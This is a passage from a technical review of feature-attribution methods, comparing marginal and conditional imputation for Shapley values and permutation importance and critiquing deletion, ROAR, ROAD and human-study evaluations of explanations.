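If an applicant's income contributes 12 points and the average contribution of income is 4, the attribution is 8. InstaSHAP, which James Enouen and Yan Liu published in 2025, builds on this connection. It trains an additive model so that a single run produces the Shapley values. Enouen and Liu also argue that SHAP shares the main weakness of additive models, which is that a list of separate contributions can't represent how features interact.

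That weakness is serious for the alarm, because whether a sensor reading of 1 sounds or silences it depends on the other two sensors, and no sum of four separate curves can reproduce this. Developers can add terms for pairs of features, which means more plots to read, but the alarm would need terms for larger groups as well. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for some very simple functions, and proposes giving credit to groups of features instead.

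Correlated features are also still a problem. When two columns match, like sex and title on an application form, a model can use either one without changing any real applicant's score. The curves correctly show which version the developer built, but nothing in the data favors that version. An auditor who has to explain a bank's existing black box also can't choose the model's form. An additive copy would be a surrogate, with the errors that surrogates introduce.

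## Unused features and impossible inputs

Supporters of marginal and conditional imputation disagree about whether a feature the model never uses can deserve credit. They also disagree about whether an explanation should depend on what the model does with inputs that never occur. Both questions arise when two columns carry much the same information, such as sex and title.

### Seven unused features in a diabetes model

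Sundararajan and Najmi used records of 442 diabetes patients to argue that features a model doesn't use should get no attribution. The records contain age, sex, body-mass index (BMI), blood pressure and six blood measurements, and the model predicts how far the disease will progress in a year. They fitted the model with Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets the coefficients of less useful features to zero. Only three features had nonzero coefficients: BMI (399), one of the blood measurements (291) and blood pressure (4.9). The other seven, including age and sex, can take any value without changing a prediction.

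Baseline Shapley gave those seven features zero credit, but conditional imputation with exact matching gave all of them some. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that this could mislead a fairness audit. Even if a developer has obeyed a rule against using sex in a model, a conditional explanation can show a large attribution for sex, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

Exact matching works badly on data like these, so the sizes of the seven attributions mean little. But a better estimate wouldn't bring them to zero. Suppose a model outputs 10x₁ and ignores x₂. Both features follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is ρ. For someone with a 1 on both, learning x₂ raises the best guess for x₁ from 0 to ρ, so v({2}) = 10ρ. Once x₁ is in the kept set, x₂ adds nothing. Its attribution is therefore ½ × 10ρ = 5ρ, or 2 points when ρ = 0.4.

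This doesn't violate Shapley's condition that a player who never changes v gets nothing. Home ownership never changes the lender's score, but under conditional imputation it raises v from 5 to 8, so the condition doesn't apply to it. Janzing and colleagues make the same distinction between the model and v, but object that people want to know whether the model depends on the feature.

Conditional credit can also mislead people about features the model does use. In another example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the model is f = 100x + y, and the only records are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), all equally common. Raising y from 0 to 1 always adds 1 to the output, but y's attribution is about +16.1 at (1, 0) and −7.9 at (1, 1). This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so an observer who learns that y is 0 can expect a high output. Someone who used these attributions to try to raise the output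 would lower y, which would reduce the output by 1.

### Credit as a sign of a stand-in

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) see a use for giving credit to unused features. They trained a linear model on US health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not BMI. They then added BMI to the list of features to explain. Marginal imputation gave BMI no credit, while conditional imputation gave it some and the other features relatively less, presumably because waist circumference is closely related to BMI.

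If the left-out feature is sensitive, the same procedure becomes a test for bias. A lender might remove race from its model but keep the postcode, which can carry much of the same information. Marginal imputation gives race zero credit no matter how strongly the postcode reflects it, while conditional imputation can give race some credit, which would alert an auditor.

The attribution for race would only be an alert, since it doesn't show which feature is standing in for race. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that analyzing correlations can also find stand-ins.

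### Advice for a borrower and leads for a biologist

Chen and colleagues conclude that the right imputation depends on the purpose, and they illustrate this with two cases. In the first, a person wants to know what to change to get a loan. They trained a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to get the log odds of default, on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. For each borrower, they ranked the features by their Shapley values and replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with average values. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk far more than following the conditional ranking, which gave some credit to correlated features that have little or no effect on the output.

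The test guarantees marginal imputation an advantage, because replacing a feature with its average in a linear model lowers the output by exactly the marginal attribution. It is still fair for applicants who can change one value without changing the others, but few can. Asking for a smaller loan, for example, usually lowers the monthly repayment too. The people in the dataset had already received loans, so the experiment also doesn't show whether refused applicants would find the explanations useful.

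In the second case, a biologist wants to find the genes that determine how patients respond to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. They simulated the drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so they knew which of the 1,000 genes mattered. They trained a Lasso model and ranked the genes by the average size of their attributions. However many genes they counted from the top, the conditional ranking included more of the 40 than the marginal one.

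Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Suppose genes A and B rise and fall together, but only A affects the response. Noise in the data may lead Lasso to keep B and drop A, and marginal imputation then gives A an attribution of zero. A biologist who tests only genes with nonzero attributions would test B, find no effect and never test A. Conditional imputation gives both genes nonzero attributions, so the biologist would test both. The experiment on B would still be wasted, but that is probably better than missing A.

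However, the biologist can get a similar result by changing the model. Elastic Net, another form of regression, tends to give correlated features similar coefficients. With marginal attributions, it recovered more of the 40 genes than Lasso did, and Chen and colleagues report that it worked about as well as Lasso with conditional attributions. The conditional calculation took six hours, while tuning and fitting Elastic Net took seconds. This weakens the argument for conditional imputation in the case that favours it, at least for linear models, the only kind they tested.

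### Three models that agree on every real case

Suppose a lender checks employment twice. The first feature, x₁, is 1 if applicants report having a job, and the second, x₂, is 1 if the tax office confirms it. The two have always matched, and half of the applicants have a job. Three developers build models:

$$f=10x_1,\qquad g=10x_2,\qquad h=10x_1+100\,x_1(1-x_2)$$

All three give 10 to every applicant with a job and 0 to everyone else, so no test on real applicants can distinguish them. They differ only when the two answers conflict. The attributions in the table are for an applicant with a job, (1, 1), who scores 10. The average score is 5.

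| Model | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 1) | Marginal attributions | Conditional attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 10 | 0 | (5, 0) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| g | 0 | 10 | (0, 5) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| h | 110 | 0 | (30, −25) | (2.5, 2.5) |

Under conditional imputation, keeping either feature fixes the other at 1. That makes v({1}) and v({2}) both 10 for every model, and the 5 points split evenly. Under marginal imputation, keeping x₁ leaves x₂ at 1 half the time and at 0 half the time. For h, this gives v({1}) = ½ × 10 + ½ × 110 = 60, while v({2}) = ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. The attributions are

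$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(60-5)+\tfrac12(10-5)=30$$

$$\phi_2=\tfrac12(5-5)+\tfrac12(10-60)=-25$$

A defender of conditional imputation would call the result for h a distortion, because the explanation attributes a loss of 25 points to the tax office's confirmation even though no applicant has ever scored more than 10. If we replace the 100 in h with any number c, the scores of real applicants stay the same, but the attributions become (5 + c/4, −c/4). Two models with identical records of accuracy can therefore have marginal explanations that differ by any amount.

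A defender of marginal imputation would say that the conditional result is the distorted one, because it gives three different programs the same explanation. If the connection to the tax office fails and x₂ arrives as 0 for everyone, f will still work. Under g, every applicant will score 0, and under h, everyone who reports a job will score 110. An engineer would want to know this in advance but could not learn it from (2.5, 2.5). The conditional explanation of f also gives half the credit to a field that f never uses.

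Both descriptions are accurate. The attributions of 30 and −25 follow from what h does, and the even split follows from what an observer can learn from either answer. Methods that restrict replacements to realistic combinations, such as ManifoldShap and RelShap, agree with conditional imputation here because they allow only (0, 0) and (1, 1). Someone could also design a model so that its behaviour on unrealistic inputs makes its explanations misleading.

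### What shuffling a column measures

Permutation importance ranks features over a whole dataset. It shuffles one column of a table, runs the model and measures how much the model's error grows. Each record gets another record's value in that column, so the method is marginal imputation applied to one feature at a time, and it produces impossible inputs for the same reason.

In *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), Hooker, Mentch and Zhou argue against the method, particularly when features depend strongly on each other. They simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features, each between 0 and 1, plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, the sixth had 0, and the others had 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. When the first two features were strongly correlated, they tended to rank higher in machine-learning models, although their weights had not changed.

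Hooker and colleagues blame extrapolation, which means predicting where there are no training data. They demonstrated it with 100 random forests and two correlated features, x₁ and x₂, of which only x₁ affected the outcome. Each tree divides the possible inputs into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training records in each box. An input with a low x₁ and a high x₂ has no training records nearby, so its box may contain records that resemble it only in x₂. Those records also have a high x₁, which makes the prediction too high. The forest's output therefore rises with x₂ in the empty region, and shuffling x₂ makes it look important. The predictions of 100 neural networks varied much more away from the training data than near it, and these fluctuations also inflated the importance of x₂.

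They recommend either drawing the new values conditional on the other features, or training a new model after removing or replacing the column. In ten simulated datasets of 200 records each, these alternatives ranked the features in nearly the same order. All of them gave the first two features less importance when the correlation was 0.9 than when the features were independent.

That doesn't make the lower figure the correct one. For a linear model fitted by least squares, Hooker and colleagues show that shuffling feature j and drawing it conditionally increase the average squared error by different amounts:

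$$\text{shuffled: }\;2\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)\qquad\quad\text{conditional: }\;2\beta_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j\mid\text{other features})$$

A feature spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so shuffling one with a weight of 1 adds 0.167 to the model's squared error, whatever its correlations. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, 2026) calculated that at a correlation of 0.9, the conditional importance of the first two features is only 0.033, lower than the 0.044 for the feature with a weight of 0.5.

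Borgonovo and colleagues treat the conditional figures as the truth. They repeated the simulation 50 times with 2,000 records. In linear models and neural networks, shuffling gave the two correlated features about the same importance as when the features were independent, while in random forests it gave them more. They count both results as wrong, which is hard to accept for the linear model. The true relationship is a weighted sum, and the model accounted for about 99% of the variation in new data, so its predictions should be roughly right even for combinations that never occur. The gap between 0.167 and 0.033 comes from the choice of definition. The random forest differs because the impossible inputs also led to bad predictions.

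*One Permutation Is All You Need* (2025) distinguishes a feature's importance in the population, in a whole class of models and in one trained model. Retraining without a feature measures how easily a class of models can replace it. In the lender's data, x₁ and x₂ have the same values, so a new model trained without one of them would lose nothing. Each would therefore get zero importance, although a model without both would be useless. For this reason, Hooker and colleagues suggest removing correlated features in pairs as well.

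They also compared the two approaches on real data, using a random forest that predicts hourly bike rentals from 14 features. Temperature was important when they shuffled it and kept the same forest, but quite unimportant when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data. The new forest can presumably get much of the same information from the season and the other weather features. The retraining result can help an analyst choose which features to collect, but it doesn't show that the original forest ignored temperature.

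### A tax rate worth 448

Borgonovo and colleagues found a real model that behaves much like h. It is a linear regression with added terms for pairs of features, trained on the Boston housing data. It accounted for 92% of the variation in house values in the test data, more than their neural network or random forest did. For one record, with a market value of 8.8 and a predicted value of 6.0, SHAP gave the tax rate an attribution of 448. The average value in the data is 22.5, so the other features must have received about −465 between them. During the calculation, the model produced outputs as low as −1000 for mixed inputs.

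They also calculated permutation importance with a restricted shuffle. They transformed each feature to follow a bell curve, predicted it from the other features, shuffled only the prediction errors and then reversed the transformation. The importance of the share of land zoned for large plots fell from about 220 to 0.72, and that of crime fell from about 95 to 0.65.

The restriction made much less difference for the random forest. A forest's predictions are averages of outcomes in the training data, so they can't reach −1000 however strange the input is. Borgonovo and colleagues also describe the effect on the neural network as low, which is doubtful because one of its two most important features, access to highways, was about four times as important with ordinary shuffling as with the restricted version.

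The attribution of 448 correctly reflects a dangerous property of the regression. A city planner should know about this property before applying the model to a district with an unusual mix of taxes and roads, but the number is useless to a homeowner asking why the predicted price is low.

### What would settle it for a given use

Many disputes about unused features disappear once the user says what the explanation is for, because the user's question can often be checked more directly. If a regulator wants to know whether a program uses the sex field, it can change only that field in a large sample of applications and see whether any score changes. It doesn't matter that some of the altered applications are unrealistic, since the question is how the program behaves. If no score changes, the regulator has good evidence that an attribution of zero is right for this purpose, although the sample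 could miss a rare case in which the program uses the field.

If the regulator wants to know whether the scores still reflect sex, it can try to predict applicants' sex from their scores. Success would show that other features carry the information, even if the program never reads the sex field. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a more elaborate fairness check that feeds one model's Shapley values into a second model. The paper compares marginal and conditional values on four prediction tasks from US census data, a sensible precaution when the choice between them might affect the result. To find out whether a gene matters, the biologist needs an experiment that changes the gene's activity and measures the response to the drug, because neither kind of attribution can settle the question.

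Whether an explanation should count impossible inputs depends on whether they will stay impossible. Bank Underground's *Explainability in machine learning* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, uses loan amount and monthly repayment as an example of correlated features that can distort explanations. A £200,000 loan with a repayment of £50 a month will never be realistic. But if interest rates rise sharply, ordinary loans will combine amounts and repayments that never occurred together in the training data. A bank that expects this should care how its model treats those loans, and it can learn more by running the model on them than from an attribution that averages them with nonsensical ones.

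If the inputs will never occur, the user still needs to know whether they affected the explanation. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, offer a test for permutation importance in random forests. It works as follows:

1. Add a column of random numbers to the data before training, so that at least one feature is certain to be independent of the others.
2. Shuffle a feature and, for each altered record, measure the average distance to the training records that share its boxes in the trees.
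3. Do the same after shuffling the random column.
4. Check whether the distances for the real feature are larger than chance would explain.

In simulations with 500 records and eight features, two of which had a correlation of 0.75, the test gave the correlated features p-values of 0.0001 to 0.0002. A low p-value means that chance is an unlikely explanation. The median p-value for the independent features was above 0.5. Another simulation had two groups of three correlated features and two independent features. Ordinary shuffling ranked the independent features last, while conditional shuffling ranked them first. The test flagged the six correlated features. A low p-value shows that shuffling took the forest far from its training data, but not that the conditional ranking suits the user's purpose, because Foote and Krizanc treat that ranking as correct.

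The test stops working when there are many features, because distances between records then become similar whether or not the inputs are realistic. Foote and Krizanc suggest first combining correlated features to reduce their number. With other kinds of model, a user can look at every output that went into the explanation, as Borgonovo and colleagues did with the Boston record. Outputs far outside the normal range, such as a house price of −1000, are a clear warning of unrealistic inputs. Normal outputs are weaker evidence that the inputs are realistic, since g gives only 0 or 10 even when the lender's two employment records conflict.

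## How to tell whether one imputation is better

A user who knows what an explanation is for can rule out some imputations, but still needs evidence that the attributions are good. Nobody has a list of correct attributions for a real model, so researchers rely on indirect tests. The most common test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's output falls. The test has to replace the removed features with something, so it needs its own imputation.

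### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test, which image researchers also call pixel flipping, has four steps:

1. Rank the features by attribution, from highest to lowest.
2. Replace the top feature and run the model.
3. Replace the next feature as well, run the model again, and continue until no real values are left.
4. Average the outputs from all the steps, including the one for the original input.

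In a deletion test, a low average is good because it means the output fell soon after the first features were removed. An insertion test starts with every feature replaced and restores the real values from the top of the ranking down, so a high average is good. Some researchers instead delete from the bottom of the ranking and look for a high average. With a fixed fill, this gives the same average as the insertion test, because the model runs on the same inputs in the opposite order.

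The choice of fill can determine which feature an explanation credits. Suppose a picture consists of a black patch and a white patch. A classifier outputs 0.9 for this picture and 0.1 for any picture whose two patches are the same colour. If the fill is black, replacing the black patch changes nothing, but replacing the white patch lowers the output to 0.1, so the white patch gets all 0.8 of the credit. If the fill is white, the black patch gets it instead.

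| Explanation made with | Goes first | Outputs with black fill | Average | Outputs with white fill | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black baseline | White patch | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.63 |
| White baseline | Black patch | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.37 |

Each explanation scores highest on the test that fills in missing values the same way it does, so neither result shows which baseline is better. Tests that filled in blur or average colours likewise raised the scores of baselines that resembled those fills.

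The output can also fall because the altered input looks strange. As a control for the deletion test, *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) removed pixels at random, filling them once with zeros and once with noise. It concluded that lost information and the strangeness of isolated pixels both lower the output. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, used simple inpainting to avoid visible artefacts. With integrated gradients, the output fell fastest at first but then levelled off. The review connects this with adversarial examples, which are small changes that cause a network to make errors. A steep early drop can therefore mean that an explanation highlights pixels that are easy to exploit.

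### Retrain after each removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain") to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of unfamiliar inputs. The researchers remove the same share of top-ranked pixels from every picture, train a new network on the altered pictures and measure its accuracy. They repeat the training five times for each explanation method and each share. Because the new network is trained on pictures with gaps, such pictures are no longer unfamiliar inputs. In a test on artificial data, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features had been removed, after which the informative features began to be removed.

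However, if accuracy stays level, that doesn't prove the removed features were unimportant, because a retrained model can use other features that carry the same information. The ROAR paper acknowledges that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are removed. The test also measures a series of new models instead of the one that needs explaining. *GANMEX* (2020), which uses a generative model to produce baselines, notes that ROAR mainly indicates whether a method finds the key features of the dataset.

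Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another fault in ROAR. Suppose a network must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, which ROAR then paints grey. The retrained network can still get every picture right because the grey area shows where the object was, so ROAR would give a perfect explanation the worst possible score.

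Rong and colleagues describe this leak with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If x′ is the filled picture, M the mask that marks the removed pixels and C the correct class, then

$$I(x';C)=I(x';C\mid M)+I(M;C)-I(M;C\mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate the new network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third is the information the mask would add to the filled picture. With a single fill colour, the network can find the holes exactly, so the third term is zero and the mask's information counts in full.

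The leak is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network to classify images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using only the masks. With masks from one explanation method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

The proposed remedy is to fill in missing pixels in a way that is hard to detect. Each removed pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones. If neighbouring pixels are missing too, the method solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't learn to recognise the averages.

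They ranked eight explanation methods under different versions of the test and calculated rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Noisy neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Top pixels first and bottom pixels first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Top pixels first and bottom pixels first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, top pixels first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
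| With and without retraining, bottom pixels first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

ROAD, short for "remove and debias", skips retraining because retraining hardly changed the rankings with the new fill. Testing one explanation method this way took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

The new fill also changed which method ranked best. One of the four variants of integrated gradients averages the attributions over noisy copies of the image. When the pixels with the highest attributions were removed first, this variant ranked last with retraining and a fixed-colour fill, but best with the noisy-neighbour fill.

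The higher correlations show that the versions of the test now agree, but they could agree on a wrong ranking. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and ROAD both have a persistent bias towards blurry attribution maps. Blurring a finished map adds no information about the model, so if the blurred map scores better, the test is at fault.

### Forty versions of one test

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much the set-up of a deletion test affects how it ranks explanation methods. They combined five imputations, four patch sizes and two image classifiers into 40 versions of the test, and used each to rank the same methods on 100 photographs. Deleting the most important patches first produced 17 different rankings, and deleting the least important first produced 23.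 A researcher who wants to promote a particular method could therefore look for a version that ranks it first.

Blücher and colleagues compared fills by removing patches at random and recording how much probability the classifier still gave to the original class. They consider a fill reliable if this probability stays high. By this measure, the choice of fill mattered more than the number of patches, their shape or the classifier. The probability fell steeply with patches from random training photographs, which amount to marginal imputation, because they added evidence for other classes. It stayed highest with a diffusion model, which generates plausible content for the gaps.

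The same fill can disrupt one classifier's predictions but not another's. Two of the classifiers were both ResNet-50s, but they were trained differently. The one with more elaborate training had learned to ignore patches of constant colour and still recognised heavily covered pictures. So a person can't judge by eye whether a fill will disrupt a model's predictions.

But the probability may be high either because the fill leaves the remaining evidence undisturbed or because it puts the removed evidence back, as when an inpainting model paints another face on a dog. Removing patches at random can't distinguish between these two causes.

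Blücher and colleagues then combined the two orders of deletion by subtracting the average for top-first deletion from the average for bottom-first deletion. A random ranking scores zero on average, whichever fill is used. Combining the orders reduced the number of different rankings from 17 and 23 to 7, and the remaining disagreements were among neighbouring and low-ranked methods.

The combined score doesn't remove the circularity. In the two-patch example, the black-baseline explanation scores 0.63 − 0.37 = 0.26 with black fill and −0.26 with white fill, and these scores are reversed for the white-baseline explanation. Blücher and colleagues' own figures show the effect on real pictures. They computed Shapley values with four imputations and tested each set of values with all four. The table shows, in thousandths, how far each explanation's combined score falls below that of the explanation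 that used the same imputation as the test.

| Explanation made with | Tested with average colour | Tested with training patches | Tested with colours from the picture | Tested with surrounding pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0 | 65.2 | 6.6 | 70.1 |
| Training patches | 1.0 | 0 | −1.5 | 47.6 |
| Colours from the picture | 10.6 | 60.9 | 0 | 62.1 |
| Surrounding pixels | 43.5 | 72.4 | 35.8 | 0 |

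The matching explanation scored best in three of the four columns and was narrowly beaten in the other. The average-colour and surrounding-pixel explanations each ranked last in the test that used the other's imputation method.

Blücher and colleagues find the results reassuring because even the worst mismatched Shapley explanation scored 0.40 in the surrounding-pixel test, while the best method of a different kind scored 0.35. This supports using the test to compare Shapley values with other methods, although the mismatch lowered the score by 0.07, more than the 0.05 difference between those two scores. The test is little help in choosing between imputations because it favors explanations that use the same imputation as the test.

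### Paint in another class

Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, replace the top-ranked patches with evidence for a specific alternative. Suppose a classifier's first choice for a picture is "cat" and its second choice is "dog". The test works as follows:

1. Mark the top 10% of patches in the explanation.
2. Give the picture to Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and have it repaint those patches with the prompt "dog".
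3. Run the classifier. If its first choice isn't "dog", the score is 0.
4. If it is "dog", explain that prediction with the same method. The score is the share of the new top patches that either lie in the repainted area or already ranked highly for "dog" in the original picture.
5. Repeat with larger areas, up to 50%, and average over many pictures.

Requiring one particular class filters out accidental results, such as a cat classified as a "jigsaw puzzle" because of the holes. Cohen and colleagues compared the average score of real explanation methods with the score of random maps, on a scale from 0 to 1. For three convolutional networks, the gaps between these scores were 0.49, 0.55 and 0.69 with their test, and 0.26, 0.18 and 0.32 when they deleted pixels. On a vision transformer, blurring and average colours worked about as well as their test.

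The fourth step has a weakness, because it scores an explanation method against that method's own output. A method that produced the same map for every picture would get a full score whenever the prediction changed, since its new top patches would be the same as the old ones. Random maps lose points for being inconsistent. If the program draws a fresh random map that covers 30% of the picture, only about half of it will fall in the areas that count. Part of the gap between the methods and random maps therefore comes from the scoring rule, and Cohen and colleagues found that the methods' scores were closer together without it.

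The generator also limits the test. It repaints scattered single pixels poorly, so the test uses patches, which may favour explanations that mark one compact area. SmoothGrad, which produces scattered maps, ranked first for convolutional networks in the older tests, but Grad-CAM or FullGrad ranked first in the new one. Cohen and colleagues also had to leave out classes that Stable Diffusion couldn't draw recognisably, which left 661 classes for two of the networks.

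To check the rankings, Cohen and colleagues showed 22 people pairs of maps for pictures on which their test and an older one ranked different methods higher. Across 656 responses, people overwhelmingly chose the map from the method that the new test ranked higher. Cohen and colleagues take this as evidence that these maps are both more convincing and more faithful to the classifier. The study supports only the first claim, because people can judge whether a map marks the cat in a picture but not whether the classifier relied on the cat or on the sofa behind it.

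### Data with a known answer

Artificial data avoid some of these problems because the researchers know how they made them. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, created pictures of birds from which a program can remove an entire part and still leave a meaningful picture. The change in the model's output shows how much that part mattered, at least compared with a bird that lacks it.

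The benchmark *MotionBench-XAI* (Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane, November 2026) goes further and calculates the exact Shapley values. It uses five artificial datasets of moving body joints, generated from known distributions, so the correct fill can be worked out for every kept set. It tests ten explanation methods with three ways of grouping the measurements into features: by time window, by joint, and by each joint within each window.

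Error is measured as 1 minus the correlation between the estimated and exact attributions, so 0 is perfect and 1 means no correlation. Marginal methods are compared with exact marginal attributions, and conditional methods with exact conditional ones. The table shows two of the datasets, the second of which imitates walking, with strongly linked joints and repeating movements.

| Imputation | First dataset, time windows | Walking, time windows | Walking, joints |
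|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Learned conditional (autoencoder) | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| Learned conditional (flow model) | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Gaussian formula | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Draws from the true conditional distribution | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

Marginal and conditional imputation normally involve running the model on each filled input and averaging the outputs. Papillon and colleagues define v(S) differently in their benchmark: they average the filled values first and run the model once on the result. The threefold difference in the first column therefore doesn't show that a good conditional imputer is three times as accurate as marginal imputation.

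Averaging the inputs before running the model can give a very different answer from running the model on each input and averaging the outputs, as with the k-means summaries of background data. If a walker's left foot is 50 cm ahead half the time and 50 cm behind the other half, the average position has the feet side by side, which a model may treat as standing still. The two methods are guaranteed to agree only when the model is linear, but the classifiers in this benchmark were neural networks.

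Nearly all of the marginal method's error of 0.36 comes from averaging only five random draws. The artificial data average zero at every joint, so the exact marginal fill in this benchmark is zero. The small number of draws also affects the last row of the table, where five draws from the true conditional distribution gave an error of 0.21. The autoencoder's error was lower, at 0.12, although no imputer can have a better distribution than the true one. Papillon and colleagues explain that a learned imputer whose draws vary less can land closer to the average. The first column therefore measures the noise in five draws as well as the quality of each imputer.

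On the walking data, the autoencoder's error rose to 0.87 when features were grouped into time windows. Because the movement repeats, each window contains much the same information as the others, and the exact conditional attributions are almost equal. The correlation then depends on tiny differences that an imperfect imputer easily gets wrong. The autoencoder's average error in the size of the attributions was also nearly three times that of the true distribution, so the choice of measure only partly explains the poor result. Grouping by joint lowered the error from 0.87 to 0.22. Papillon and colleagues conclude that the grouping matters more than the imputer. That holds for the conditional methods on this dataset, but the marginal error was 0.16 with either grouping.

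Their clearest result is that an imputation's measured error depends on the choice of target. On the first dataset, the same zero-imputation explanations had an error of 0.00 against the exact marginal attributions and 0.25 against the exact conditional ones. Against the conditional target, zero imputation did about as well as the Gaussian formula (0.24) and better than the flow model (0.41), although both of those methods are meant to estimate that target. Benchmarks with a single target, such as those of Aas and colleagues and of Janzing and colleagues, can't separate the effect of the target from estimation error.

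### Two scores, two winners

Papillon and colleagues also used real data, for which they had no exact answers. One dataset contains recordings of people with Parkinson's disease walking, and two models predict how severe their symptoms are. The researchers applied two standard scores, for which higher is better. The first is the correlation, across many sets of hidden features, between the features' combined attributions and the drop in the model's output. The second is a deletion test, which measures how far the output falls as the top-ranked features are removed.

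| Imputation, time windows | Correlation, model A | Correlation, model B | Deletion, model A | Deletion, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.86 | 0.46 | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| Mean | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Marginal | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Flow model | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Marginal imputation scores best on correlation, and mean imputation scores best on deletion. Both scores were computed with each method's own imputation replacing the hidden features, so the test differed between methods. An imputation that sharply lowers the model's output can get the best deletion score for that reason alone, even if another method ranks the features equally well. Correlation is less sensitive to the size of the drop, but it favors attributions that match the drops produced by their own imputation.

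Researchers can test an imputer without using the explained model. Papillon and colleagues hid one feature, had the imputer reconstruct it, and correlated the reconstruction with the real values. As controls, they also tried copying the most similar visible part of the same recording and running the imputer with everything hidden.

Controls are essential for interpreting reconstruction scores. On the walking data, the learned imputers reconstructed a hidden joint almost perfectly. But copying another joint scored 0.97, and running the imputers with everything hidden scored 0.99, so the high score doesn't show that they used the visible joints. On twelve-channel heart recordings, they reconstructed a hidden channel with a correlation of about 0.95 while both controls scored around zero, which shows that they did use the rest of the recording. When a time window was missing from all twelve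 channels, the correlation was only 0.05 to 0.10. An analyst could therefore reasonably trust these imputers when explaining which channel mattered, but not when explaining which part of the recording mattered.

### Ask the people who use them

A test on people does not require choosing how to fill in missing features, because it measures what people do with an explanation. An April 2026 study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, from the fraud-detection company Feedzai and the University of Porto, used such a test to compare eight definitions of v(S). For each case, participants saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four largest attributions and short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". They decided whether the case was risky, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

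The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 60% chance has odds of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. An odds ratio multiplies those odds. If people call the average explanation clear 60% of the time, a ratio of 1.52 raises the odds to 2.28, a probability of about 70%. A ratio of 0.57 lowers them to 0.86, a probability of about 46%. The table compares clarity with that of the average explanation, and confidence with that when no explanation is given. It also shows the deletion and insertion scores from the same study.

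| Definition of v(S) | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Mean baseline | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform random values | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal, drawn together | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Marginal, each feature drawn separately | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
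| Values that would change the decision | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Records with a chosen range of outputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

People found the two definitions with the best insertion scores the least clear. The two marginal versions had identical scores on both tests but clarity ratios of 1.18 and 1.52 (standard errors 0.14 and 0.19), though that difference could be chance. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also found that the standard scores didn't predict higher clarity or confidence across individual cases.

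People preferred explanations made by drawing each feature separately, which is surprising because this method produces the most impossible inputs. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues suggest that explanations true to the model may be easier to understand. But participants saw only the bars and the reasons, not the replacement values, so their preference must come from which features appeared and how long their bars were.

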